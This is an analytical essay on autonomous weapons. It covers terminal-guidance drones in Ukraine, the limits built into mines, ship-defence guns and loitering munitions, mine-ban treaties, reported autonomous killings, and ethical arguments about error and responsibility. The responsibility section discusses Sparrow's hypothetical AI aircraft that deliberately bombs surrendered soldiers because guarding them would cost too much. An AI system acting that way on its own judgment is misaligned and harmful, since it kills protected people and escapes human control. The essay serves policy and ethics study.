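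Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review unless its users intend it to work autonomously in some mode. The exemption gives developers a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label. Because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage, two missiles with identical seekers could be classified differently.

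### Drones that finish the attack alone

At first, pilots wearing video goggles flew small attack drones in Ukraine by radio all the way to impact. Both armies responded by placing jammers around valuable vehicles and positions, so the radio link often failed in the last few hundred metres. Developers then added software to fly that final stretch, a function they call terminal guidance or last-mile targeting.

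The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village by the Russian border. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A pilot and a navigator flew a third drone, called a Bumblebee, high above the village. They compared its camera image with a map, agreed on the building and locked on to it. The pilot then flipped a switch. The drone lost contact on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

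The two men chose the building and the moment of attack, and the drone steered itself. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a report for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, separates weapons that apply force in response to their sensors from those for which a person sets the specific place and time. The drone used in the Borysivka attack is close to the second kind. The building was stationary and hard to mistake for another during a short dive.

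Vehicles are more difficult targets. The New York Times also watched the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics test its terminal guidance module on a car. The pilot placed a cursor over the car and approved the attack, and the drone followed the car through every turn until he took back control at the last moment. The test was easy because it took place in daylight, with the car in constant view and no trees, traffic or parked vehicles to interfere with tracking. At one point the pilot turned the drone around, and the cursor marked the van he was sitting in as a possible target. The software could evidently lock onto whatever he pointed at, so he alone had to judge whether something was a proper target.

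Such drones have quickly become more common. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) found that neither side was using AI-enabled drones at scale. By the end of that year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, but this was still a small share of the drones Ukraine used, which the Australian Army Research Centre puts at more than 200,000 a month in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that from the spring of 2026 larger fixed-wing drones with the same function were regularly hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

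The evidence on success rates is thinner than the evidence on use. CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, gives figures both with and without automation, while the other three sources each cover only one side of the comparison. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats what an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 about manually flown drones. DroneXL (2026) repeats a New York Times figure for drones supplied by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose venture makes the Bumblebee. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* covers the TFL-1, a module from another Ukrainian firm.

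| Source | Flown by hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| GZERO Media | 30–50% | no figure |
| DroneXL | no figure | over 70% |
| UAS Vision | no figure | 10 out of 10 in trials, about 50% in the first 20 combat uses |

CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits its own numbers only if the starting point is 20 per cent. From 10 per cent it would be seven or eight times, and from the official's 30 to 50 per cent it would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The brigade's result with the TFL-1 comes from so few attacks that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. It is still good evidence that trials overstate how well these systems work, because a module that worked half the time would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in ten trials out of ten.

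Automation very likely helps against jamming, since it removes the link that jammers attack. But Ukrainian technicians told the New York Times that these weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the drones had trouble homing on moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, though it may be describing different drones.

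A success rate also doesn't show where the drones that missed ended up, which is a more serious gap for the question of delegation. If 75 drones in 100 hit their targets, the other 25 may have fallen in empty fields or struck something nobody chose. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The same software error would have hit a bus if one had been parked there instead.

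### When steering becomes selecting

Tracking software can confuse a truck that goes behind a barn with another of the same model that comes out. If this happens after a pilot has locked a drone onto the first truck and the radio link has failed, nobody can correct the mistake. What the drone hits depends on what its software stored when the pilot locked on. If it stored only a position, the drone flies to the barn. If it stored the truck's appearance and predicted path, the drone follows the best match near where the truck should reappear. If it stored only the label "truck", the drone can follow either vehicle. A drone that cannot distinguish the two trucks will continue its attack even if it is following the wrong one.

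The odds depend heavily on the traffic. Say there is a 60 per cent chance that the chosen truck comes out while the drone is watching, and an independent chance *r* that a lookalike does. If exactly one truck appears, the chance that it is the chosen one is

0.6(1 − *r*) / (0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r*).

This is 93 per cent on a quiet road with *r* = 0.1 and 60 per cent on a supply route with *r* = 0.5, although the pilot's decision and the software are the same in both cases.

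Longer range creates more opportunities for such a swap. According to the New York Times, the early NORDA modules could take control of a drone 400 metres from the target, and by the summer of 2025 that distance had grown to 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the drone now flies on its own for 80 seconds instead of 16. In 80 seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres per second covers 1.2 km and may pass through a village.

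American policy would probably treat a strike on the second truck as an accident. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and a semi-autonomous weapon that makes this mistake has malfunctioned but is still classed as semi-autonomous. This is reasonable if the weapon's designers tried to prevent the swap. It is much less convincing if they built the software to look for another match whenever it loses the first, because the software then chooses which truck to attack and the pilot has supplied only an example of what to look for. Pilots may not be able to tell from a product's label which kind of weapon they have. RBC-Ukraine lists three modes for the TFL-1 (manual tracking, AI targeting and an enhanced mode for armoured targets), but it is unclear from these names what happens after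 the weapon loses its lock.

A designer can avoid the problem by having the drone give up when it loses the target. The US directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the set time, area and other limits to stop or to ask the operator before continuing. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. A jammed drone cannot contact its operator, so it would have to stop, which in practice means crashing somewhere harmless. That loses one cheap drone, but a unit that has spent hours getting it into position may prefer to risk letting it attack the second truck.

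The same difficulty arises with groups. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. At 30 km per hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 km of where the aircraft saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may hold tanks from other units. The article recommends that the Pentagon settle such cases when it updates the directive, as the White House ordered in 2026. The existing definition suggests that the drones, like the weapon sent after the dispersed battalion, are searching for a type of target unless something other than a tank's model ties it to the original formation.

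## Weapons that choose targets within limits people have set

Drones that hunted scattered tanks one by one would be new, but armed forces have long delegated targeting as well as steering to weapons. Navies and armies have laid mines since the nineteenth century, and whoever lays a mine does not know which ship or person will set it off. Later weapons selected targets in more sophisticated ways, usually within tight limits on the type of target, the place and the time.

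### Mines at sea

A moored contact mine floats below the surface on a cable and explodes when a hull strikes it, so its target profile includes ferries as well as warships. Russia and Japan laid thousands of mines in their war of 1904–05, and many broke loose and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that drifting mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

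The conference did not ban the weapon, but its convention required anchored mines to become harmless once they broke loose, and unanchored ones to do so within an hour of leaving their user's control. It also forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant ships. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. On that view, states were already limiting in 1907 where and for how long a machine could select targets.

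CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, chose among possible targets with no person involved after the navy had laid it. It waited on a tether in deep water, compared the sounds it detected with the stored signatures of submarines, and released a homing torpedo when it found a match. A surface ship could pass over it unharmed. CAPTOR is therefore a clearer example of target selection than a contact mine, which arguably selects nothing because it cannot ignore a ship that touches it.

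The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, describes CAPTOR and a similar mine, the PMK-2. Navies could not communicate with such mines after laying them, even to update the stored signatures. Some mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others worked until the battery ran out. The speaker who described them said that good libraries of sounds would protect civilian ships. CAPTOR's restriction to submerged submarines was probably a better safeguard than the quality of its library, since very few civilians travel in them. The US Navy has since retired CAPTOR.

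### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen list the three things its computer checks: whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. None of these checks identifies the object. Guns of this kind seldom have equipment to query an aircraft's transponder, so the speed limits have to exclude most aircraft.

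A missile flying at 300 metres per second that the radar detects at 6 km will arrive in 6,000 / 300 = 20 seconds. The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the gun has to hit the missile at a distance of 1.5 km and its bullets average 1,000 metres per second. If *D* is the distance at detection, *R* the distance of the interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the bullets' speed and *s* the time the radar needs to establish a track, the time left for a person is

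(*D* − *R*)/*v* − *R*/*u* − *s*.

With three seconds for the track, this comes to 15 − 1.5 − 3 = 10.5 seconds. A trained operator might approve one shot in that time, but probably not three shots at missiles from different directions. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, half a second is left. The crew therefore decides whether to switch the gun to automatic rather than approving each shot, although someone can still order it to stop.

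On land, a version called C-RAM protects bases by firing only at incoming projectiles, such as rockets and mortar shells, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason for the difference is that mistakes and stray rounds are more dangerous on land. C-RAM's computer receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out where it may fire, and its rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. This is encouraging, but the speaker was presenting the system, and the claim covers only reported incidents.

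Systems that defend a larger area often have more time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 100 km, which gives a crew time to identify it and approve the shot. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres per second takes 67 seconds. This helps explain why Patriot has both a manual and an automatic mode. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, also lets its crew choose how much to delegate, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Human supervision did not prevent fatal mistakes with Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003.

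Israel's Iron Dome also automates a small value judgement. It predicts where an incoming rocket will land and uses that prediction to determine whether the rocket is worth intercepting. People decided beforehand which places to protect, and the software applies their rule to each rocket. At least 89 countries had automatic air defence by 2017.

Active protection systems on tanks leave people even less time. Israel's Trophy detects an approaching rocket or missile by radar, calculates whether it would hit the vehicle, and fires a burst of metal pellets at it. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in a third of a second, so nobody can approve or veto the response. The crew decides only whether to switch the system on, usually for a whole journey.

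The main risk is to soldiers or civilians near the tank, whom Trophy's profile does not take into account. The US Army hesitated for years, partly because of this risk, and began fitting Trophy to some of its tanks only around 2020. Israel reported no civilian casualties from the system in the 2014 Gaza war. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. Its designers evidently thought a person should be able to switch it off, even though that person could not stop an individual shot.

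### Weapons that hunt radars, tanks and people

Unlike defensive guns, which wait for a target to approach, Harpy searches for one. Israel developed this loitering weapon to destroy air defence radars. Its users set the area in which it may attack. Harpy flies there, scans for radar signals and dives at a radar whose signal matches one in its library. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours and can be programmed to attack secondary targets if it does not find the preferred ones.

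In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli. Three of the four also had a mode in which a person watched through a camera. Users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for radars and to prefer a human decision for targets such as armoured vehicles. In those attacks, the operator could call off the strike until a few seconds before impact. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used one of the four, the Harop, with a person in the loop to attack Armenian positions and a bus carrying volunteers.

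Attempts to build weapons that autonomously select vehicles as targets had mixed results. The United States spent 17 years on LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon meant to recognise and attack ground targets, then cancelled it in 2007. Cost and technical problems contributed, but the US Air Force was also reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Britain fielded Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings by their radar images. Before launch, a person has to judge whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area. The later dual-mode version can also follow a laser that someone points at the target.

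Robotic sentry guns are the most controversial because they look for people. South Korea's Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night, mainly from heat and movement. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to do everything by itself, including giving a spoken warning and firing. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen this mode, but the fully autonomous mode remained available.

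### Comparing the limits

The table describes each weapon in its most autonomous mode. The entries are typical rather than exact, because users can change many of the settings.

| Weapon | Target profile | Area | Duration | Presence of civilians | Time for a person to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure of a footstep | The spot where it lies | Often years or decades | Common once fighting ends | None |
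| Moored sea mine | Contact with a hull | The spot where it floats | Months or years | Merchant and fishing vessels | None |
| CAPTOR | Sound of a submarine | Water within the torpedo's reach | Weeks or months | Very rare underwater | None |
| Phalanx | Approach, path and speed | A few km around the ship | While switched on | Usually few at sea | Seconds |
| Aegis and Patriot | Path, speed, height and transponder reply | Tens of km or more | While the threat lasts | Airliners may be near | Seconds to minutes |
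| Active protection | Projectile about to hit the vehicle | A few tens of metres | One journey | Possible beside the vehicle | Under a second |
| Harpy | Signal of a military radar | Set before launch | Hours | Depends on where the radar stands | None in the original version |
| Sentry gun | Heat and movement of a person | Up to 3 km | Indefinite | Depends on fences and warnings | Seconds, if anyone is watching |

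A rough formula shows how the limits work together. Let *λ* be the number of objects per square kilometre per hour that match the profile but that the weapon should not attack. If the weapon covers *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, and a supervisor stops a share *c* of the wrong attacks in time, then

expected wrong attacks = *λAT*(1 − *c*).

Suppose *λ* is one in 10,000. An unsupervised gun that covers 20 square kilometres for two hours would then make 0.004 wrong attacks on average. A loitering weapon that covers 500 square kilometres for six hours would find an average of 0.3 wrong matches, 75 times as many. Over a busy road, *λ* might be ten times higher, which would raise the loitering weapon's average to 3 wrong matches, although a weapon with one warhead could attack only the first.

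Each of the conditions usually cited for accepting these weapons reduces one term in the formula. Missiles, military radars and warships are *military by nature*, so a good profile of them matches few civilian objects. *Uncluttered surroundings*, such as open sea, further reduce the number of wrong matches. *Defending a fixed point* keeps the area small, and switching the weapon on only when a threat is likely keeps the time short. *Supervision* may stop some of the remaining mistakes. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons other than mines under conditions much like these. It also stresses that the target's legal status should stay the same between activation and attack, which is true of a missile but may not be true of a truck.

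The formula omits who may die if the weapon fires or fails to fire, which probably matters just as much. If Phalanx works correctly, it destroys a missile and kills nobody, and if it does not fire, the ship's crew may die. Harpy is a harder case because a radar usually has a crew, the weapon is offensive, and its users may know little about what is happening near the radar several hours after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected most states and civil society experts to find most of the systems in their survey unproblematic. They singled out loitering weapons as a case that diplomats should examine more closely, which seems right.

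### Why many states banned anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine meets almost none of the limits in the table except area. A few kilograms of pressure can set one off, so a child can trigger it as easily as a soldier. It also keeps working after its purpose is gone. If 50 soldiers a day cross a field during a three-day battle and one farmer crosses it each day afterwards, farmers will have made more crossings than the soldiers after about five months. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners against mines, recorded 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2023. Of those whose status was known, 84 per cent were civilians.

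States first tried to limit the use of mines through a protocol they agreed on in 1980 and strengthened in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. Most considered this insufficient, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines altogether. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

Some features of the treaty suggest that states objected to the delegation itself. It bans only mines that a person's presence or contact sets off, so a soldier may still watch a path and detonate a similar charge by wire. It even bans mines that deactivate themselves after a few days. The United States asked to exempt some self-destructing mines, but the negotiators refused. So the mines' long life was not the only objection, although a rule without exceptions is also easier to enforce.

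But the same treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, which no person aims either. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is stronger evidence against a general objection. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten if each bomb can detect and engage a single target object and meets other conditions, such as having a self-destruct mechanism. States treated selection by sensor as a safeguard because the alternative was to scatter explosives across the whole area.

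The two treaties are good evidence that many states will not accept a weapon that selects people by a crude profile while nobody is watching, but they provide little support for the view that a machine should never select any target. A sentry gun in autonomous mode is much closer to the banned mine than Phalanx is, even though the gun has a better sensor than the mine and someone can switch it off.

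Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026, all because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow for suspension. Leaving the treaty removes one of the clearest legal limits on letting weapons select targets, though it does not mean that a country has laid mines.

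### Strike drones that find their own targets

The older limits are also weakening for mobile weapons. The ICRC cites a wider range of targets and situations, the development of swarms, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. The evidence that armed forces want such weapons is much more certain than the evidence that they have used them autonomously.

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine still attack a target that a pilot has picked, but some software now finds the target first. Мартищенко's report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a user who says the software can mark a target a kilometre away before the pilot has seen it. If the pilot must still approve the attack, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, but removing that approval would make it autonomous.

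The best evidence that someone has let a weapon choose its own target in combat comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone tried to reach a petrol station there, hit a wall and killed three civilians with its debris, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target. Katola reports that the recognition software ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and that the investigators could read its code because it was unencrypted. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, cites a New York Times report that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

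Wreckage and readable code are better evidence than a sales brochure, but the investigators work for one side in the war. The target-selection software may also have been inactive on that flight, or someone may have entered the petrol station's position beforehand. The three people who died were apparently not the target, since the drone missed. If the investigators are right, though, Russia used autonomous target selection with hardly any of the conditions that made Phalanx acceptable. The drone was flying over a city, where people are almost always nearby and a petrol station may be an ordinary civilian object.

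The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case comes mainly from a developer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a test in which ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, adds that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, then searched for targets and attacked. Afterwards the developers found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, writes only that the drones may have killed people.

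These accounts all rely on what Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, and his company benefits if armies believe him. Finding bodies in a battle zone does not establish which weapon killed those people. The date of the test is also unclear, because Сизов places it about two years before June 2026, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. He also reports that the technology is not widely used.

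If the account is accurate, people mostly determined the targets by choosing the area, as they did with the anti-aircraft guns that fired at V-1s in 1944. But unlike the airspace those guns covered, a field near the front may contain wounded soldiers, medics or people trying to surrender, and a rule that everything inside it is a target makes no exception for them.

### Swarms and uncrewed fighters

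All the swarms that Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 were still in development or demonstration. The largest they described was a swarm of 103 tiny surveillance drones in an American test. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times in combat, usually with three drones. People still decided whether to attack, while the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. This confirms that people have delegated coordination to drones, which is different from letting them select targets.

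Larger swarms would leave less time for that human decision. If ten drones each propose a target every two minutes, one operator has 12 seconds for each proposal. The Phalanx operator in the earlier example had 10.5 seconds, but only had to judge whether a fast object was about to hit the ship. The swarm's operator might have to work out whether the people beside a truck were soldiers. Drones that react to one another can also behave in ways that nobody directly programmed. The ICRC argues that users can predict such behaviour only as a range of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could then limit a swarm's effects as the law requires.

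Uncrewed combat aircraft have so far demonstrated automated flight more than automated target selection. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Australian air force, shot down a target drone with a missile. A crewed fighter had located the target, and operators aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot. The US Air Force says people will also authorise weapon use by its uncrewed fighters, such as the YFQ-42A. If an air force later stopped requiring that authorisation, the limits on area and duration could become much looser, because these aircraft fly much further than a small drone and can carry several missiles.

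### Features that may be switched off

That possibility makes it hard to count autonomous weapons. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), which covers 24 models, relies largely on manufacturers' brochures, official fact sheets and news reports. It warns that a weapon may have autonomous features that its users have never fielded, and that its compilers do not know the rules under which crews operate the weapon. A brochure may therefore advertise an autonomous attack feature that nobody uses, or one that never worked well enough to use.

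In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. It had not established that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode, though many news reports treated the episode as the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

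Experts at the 2016 Red Cross meeting considered the opposite risk, that a weapon under human control could become autonomous. A remotely operated gun that already finds targets and waits for approval might need only a software update to fire by itself, and inspectors examining it from outside would see no difference.

Past customers sometimes resisted this step, as with LOCAAS and the Super aEgis II, but those customers were not fighting an enemy that jammed most of their radio links. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. The evidence from Ukraine does not show that this has happened. But armed forces set many of the older limits themselves, and no treaty on autonomous weapons exists to stop them from relaxing those limits. In November 2026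 the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on one, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

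## Arguments from error, responsibility and dignity

Armed forces will probably keep their self-imposed limits only as long as they see a reason for them. Philosophers and lawyers have given three main reasons for treating the choice of a target differently from a landing. A machine may attack the wrong people, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does, and a death that no person decided on may wrong the victim even if the attack is accurate. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) repeats the Red Cross's distinction between objections to the technology's limits and objections that would remain however good it became. Better software could in principle remove the worry about error, but not the one about dignity.

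### Error

The argument from error has three premises:

1. People may delegate a task that can kill only if they have good evidence beforehand of how often the machine will fail, and a way to limit the harm when it does.
2. They have both for automatic landing.
3. They do not have both for automatic target selection.

If all three are true, people may delegate landing but not target selection.

The evidence that automatic landing is safe is largely indirect. If *p* is the chance of a fatal accident on each landing, the chance of completing *n* landings without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so strong evidence of a rate below one in ten million would require some 30 million landings without a fatal accident, more than any manufacturer could fly. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails, calculate which combinations of failures would be fatal,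 simulate landings in many kinds of wind, and fly enough real landings to check the simulation.

Such a calculation can leave something out, as the 737 MAX showed. But investigators could establish from recorders and wreckage what had gone wrong. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed the faulty function to compare both sensors. The correction came too late for the people killed in the two crashes, but it applied to every aircraft of the type.

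| Safety method | Automatic landing | Automatic target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Distance from the correct path and touchdown point | Right type of object, lawful status, no excessive harm to civilians |
| Testing | Simulated and real landings in measured wind | Images and trials with objects the testers chose |
| Limits on use | Approved runways, wind and visibility | Type of target, area and time |
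| Fallback | Climb away and try again, or divert | Hold fire |
| Learning from failure | Recorders, wreckage, independent investigators | Often no access to the site and no agreed facts |

Testing software that selects targets raises a different problem. A developer could run three thousand trials on stored images in an afternoon, and three thousand without a mistake would be good evidence of an error rate below one in a thousand. But someone has to know the right answer in each trial. Testers know whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher because they parked it there, but it is much harder to know whether an attack would harm civilians excessively.

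Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports that Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic of these weapons, distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies any attack there at all. Testers could score software on the easy problem, but on the hard one they could only compare its answers with the opinions of commanders, who may disagree.

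The trials also have to resemble the war, which is difficult because soldiers who learn what triggers a weapon will disguise their vehicles. Autopilot developers don't have this problem, since wind does not change in response to an autopilot's design. Combat may not supply the missing evidence either. If a weapon mistakes a delivery van for a launcher and destroys it, its log records a destroyed launcher, and the attackers may never reach the wreck to check. U-boat crews overcounted their sinkings for a similar reason. An error rate calculated from the weapon's logs would be too low, and developers would not know what to correct.

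Holding fire seems a better fallback than any available to an aircraft, which has to come down somewhere. If a loitering weapon holds fire, the only loss may be the weapon itself, though holding fire could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. But a system needs a sign that something is wrong before it can switch to a fallback. An automatic landing system abandons the approach when its measurements disagree or show the aircraft too far from the path. A classifier that gives a van a high score as a launcher produces no such signal.

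Redundancy helps little if every channel makes the same mistake. If three classifiers all misclassified the same lorries carrying pipes as launchers, their agreement would only give the operator false confidence. Developers can add a different kind of sensor, which may show that the supposed launch tubes are pipes, but no sensor measures whether the driver is a civilian.

The premise about target selection is therefore too broad. It is convincing for people and for trucks in a village, but much less so for an incoming missile, whose speed and path the radar measures directly. In 2019 the ICRC compared weapons with civilian autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars. It doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". It distinguished *reliability*, how often a system fails, from *predictability*, how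 well people can foresee its performance in a particular circumstance. Both improve when the task is narrow and the surroundings are simple.

### Soldiers make mistakes too

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, disputes the demand for a proven low failure rate, because nobody makes that demand of soldiers. According to Schieman in the journal *Existenz*, Arkin argued in a 2009 book that soldiers frequently break the law of war, so a robot only has to do better than they do. Arkin also argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and can wait longer before firing because it has no life of its own to protect.

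Arkin relied heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had observed without reporting "staggering". Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence of cruelty and ignorance, which a machine might avoid, but it does not measure how often soldiers attack the wrong target, and that figure is needed to judge whether a machine does better.

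The two error rates may also be hard to separate. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that targeting mistakes usually come from a series of linked errors by people and machines. If an analyst supplies an old photograph and software matches a building to it, assigning the mistake to either the analyst or the software is rather arbitrary.

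Even a machine known to make fewer mistakes per attack might not protect civilians, because an army might attack more often with it. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post by the legal philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, compares a soldier who selects a wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier would make 20 mistakes and the machine 5. But if machines were so cheap that the army carried out 500 attacks, the machine would make 25. It makes more mistakes in total than the soldier once it leads to more than four times as many attacks.

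Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, avoid this problem by comparing civilians' overall risk. They borrow from engineering the idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that a product must achieve. A bridge need not survive every possible flood, and a drug may cause hallucinations in a few patients if its benefits are large enough. They argue that a weapon that sometimes killed civilians could likewise be permissible, provided that the risk to the other country's civilians was lower than the risk from an all-human army and as low as technically feasible.

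They have to explain why it is fair for one side to remove its soldiers from danger while the other side's civilians remain exposed. They use hypothetical policies for 20 million people, each with an initial 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | Risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
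| G | Risk disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, so those people can reasonably object. Policy G eliminates the risk to one group and reduces it for another, so the benefit is unequal but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think a sufficiently accurate weapon would resemble G, eliminating the risk to the user's soldiers and reducing the risk to the enemy's civilians.

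This is a persuasive answer to the claim that no failure rate could be acceptable. It does not show that any weapon meets their conditions, and they call the comparison of the two risks a "deep and difficult question". The comparison with drugs and aircraft has a political weakness. Officials who certify an airliner protect passengers in their own country and may fly on it themselves, whereas officials who certify a weapon would set the acceptable risk for foreigners who cannot vote them out and may be unable to report its failures.

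### Responsibility

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. His argument has four premises:

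1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it does.
3. The commander who sends it cannot do so either.
4. Nor can the weapon itself.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

Sparrow argues that having a responsible person is the minimum respect owed to the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Critics can reply that people often die in accidents for which nobody is to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Sparrow accepts this but objects to weapons that would make such deaths routine. Simpson and Müller add that responsibility can exist without blame. A drug company may owe a patient compensation for a side effect even though it was right to sell the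 drug. Similarly, a government could owe the relatives an explanation and a payment even when nobody deserved punishment.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the *designers*. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. But designers decide more than such parents do, since they can test the weapon and prevent it from learning after delivery. If they fail to build it to the required standard, Simpson and Müller would blame them for the resulting deaths.

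It may still be hard to find the right designer. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, warned in 2013 that no single person was likely to understand how all of a weapon's parts interact. Victims who wanted to sue the manufacturer would usually have to do so from abroad, and would often lack the money.

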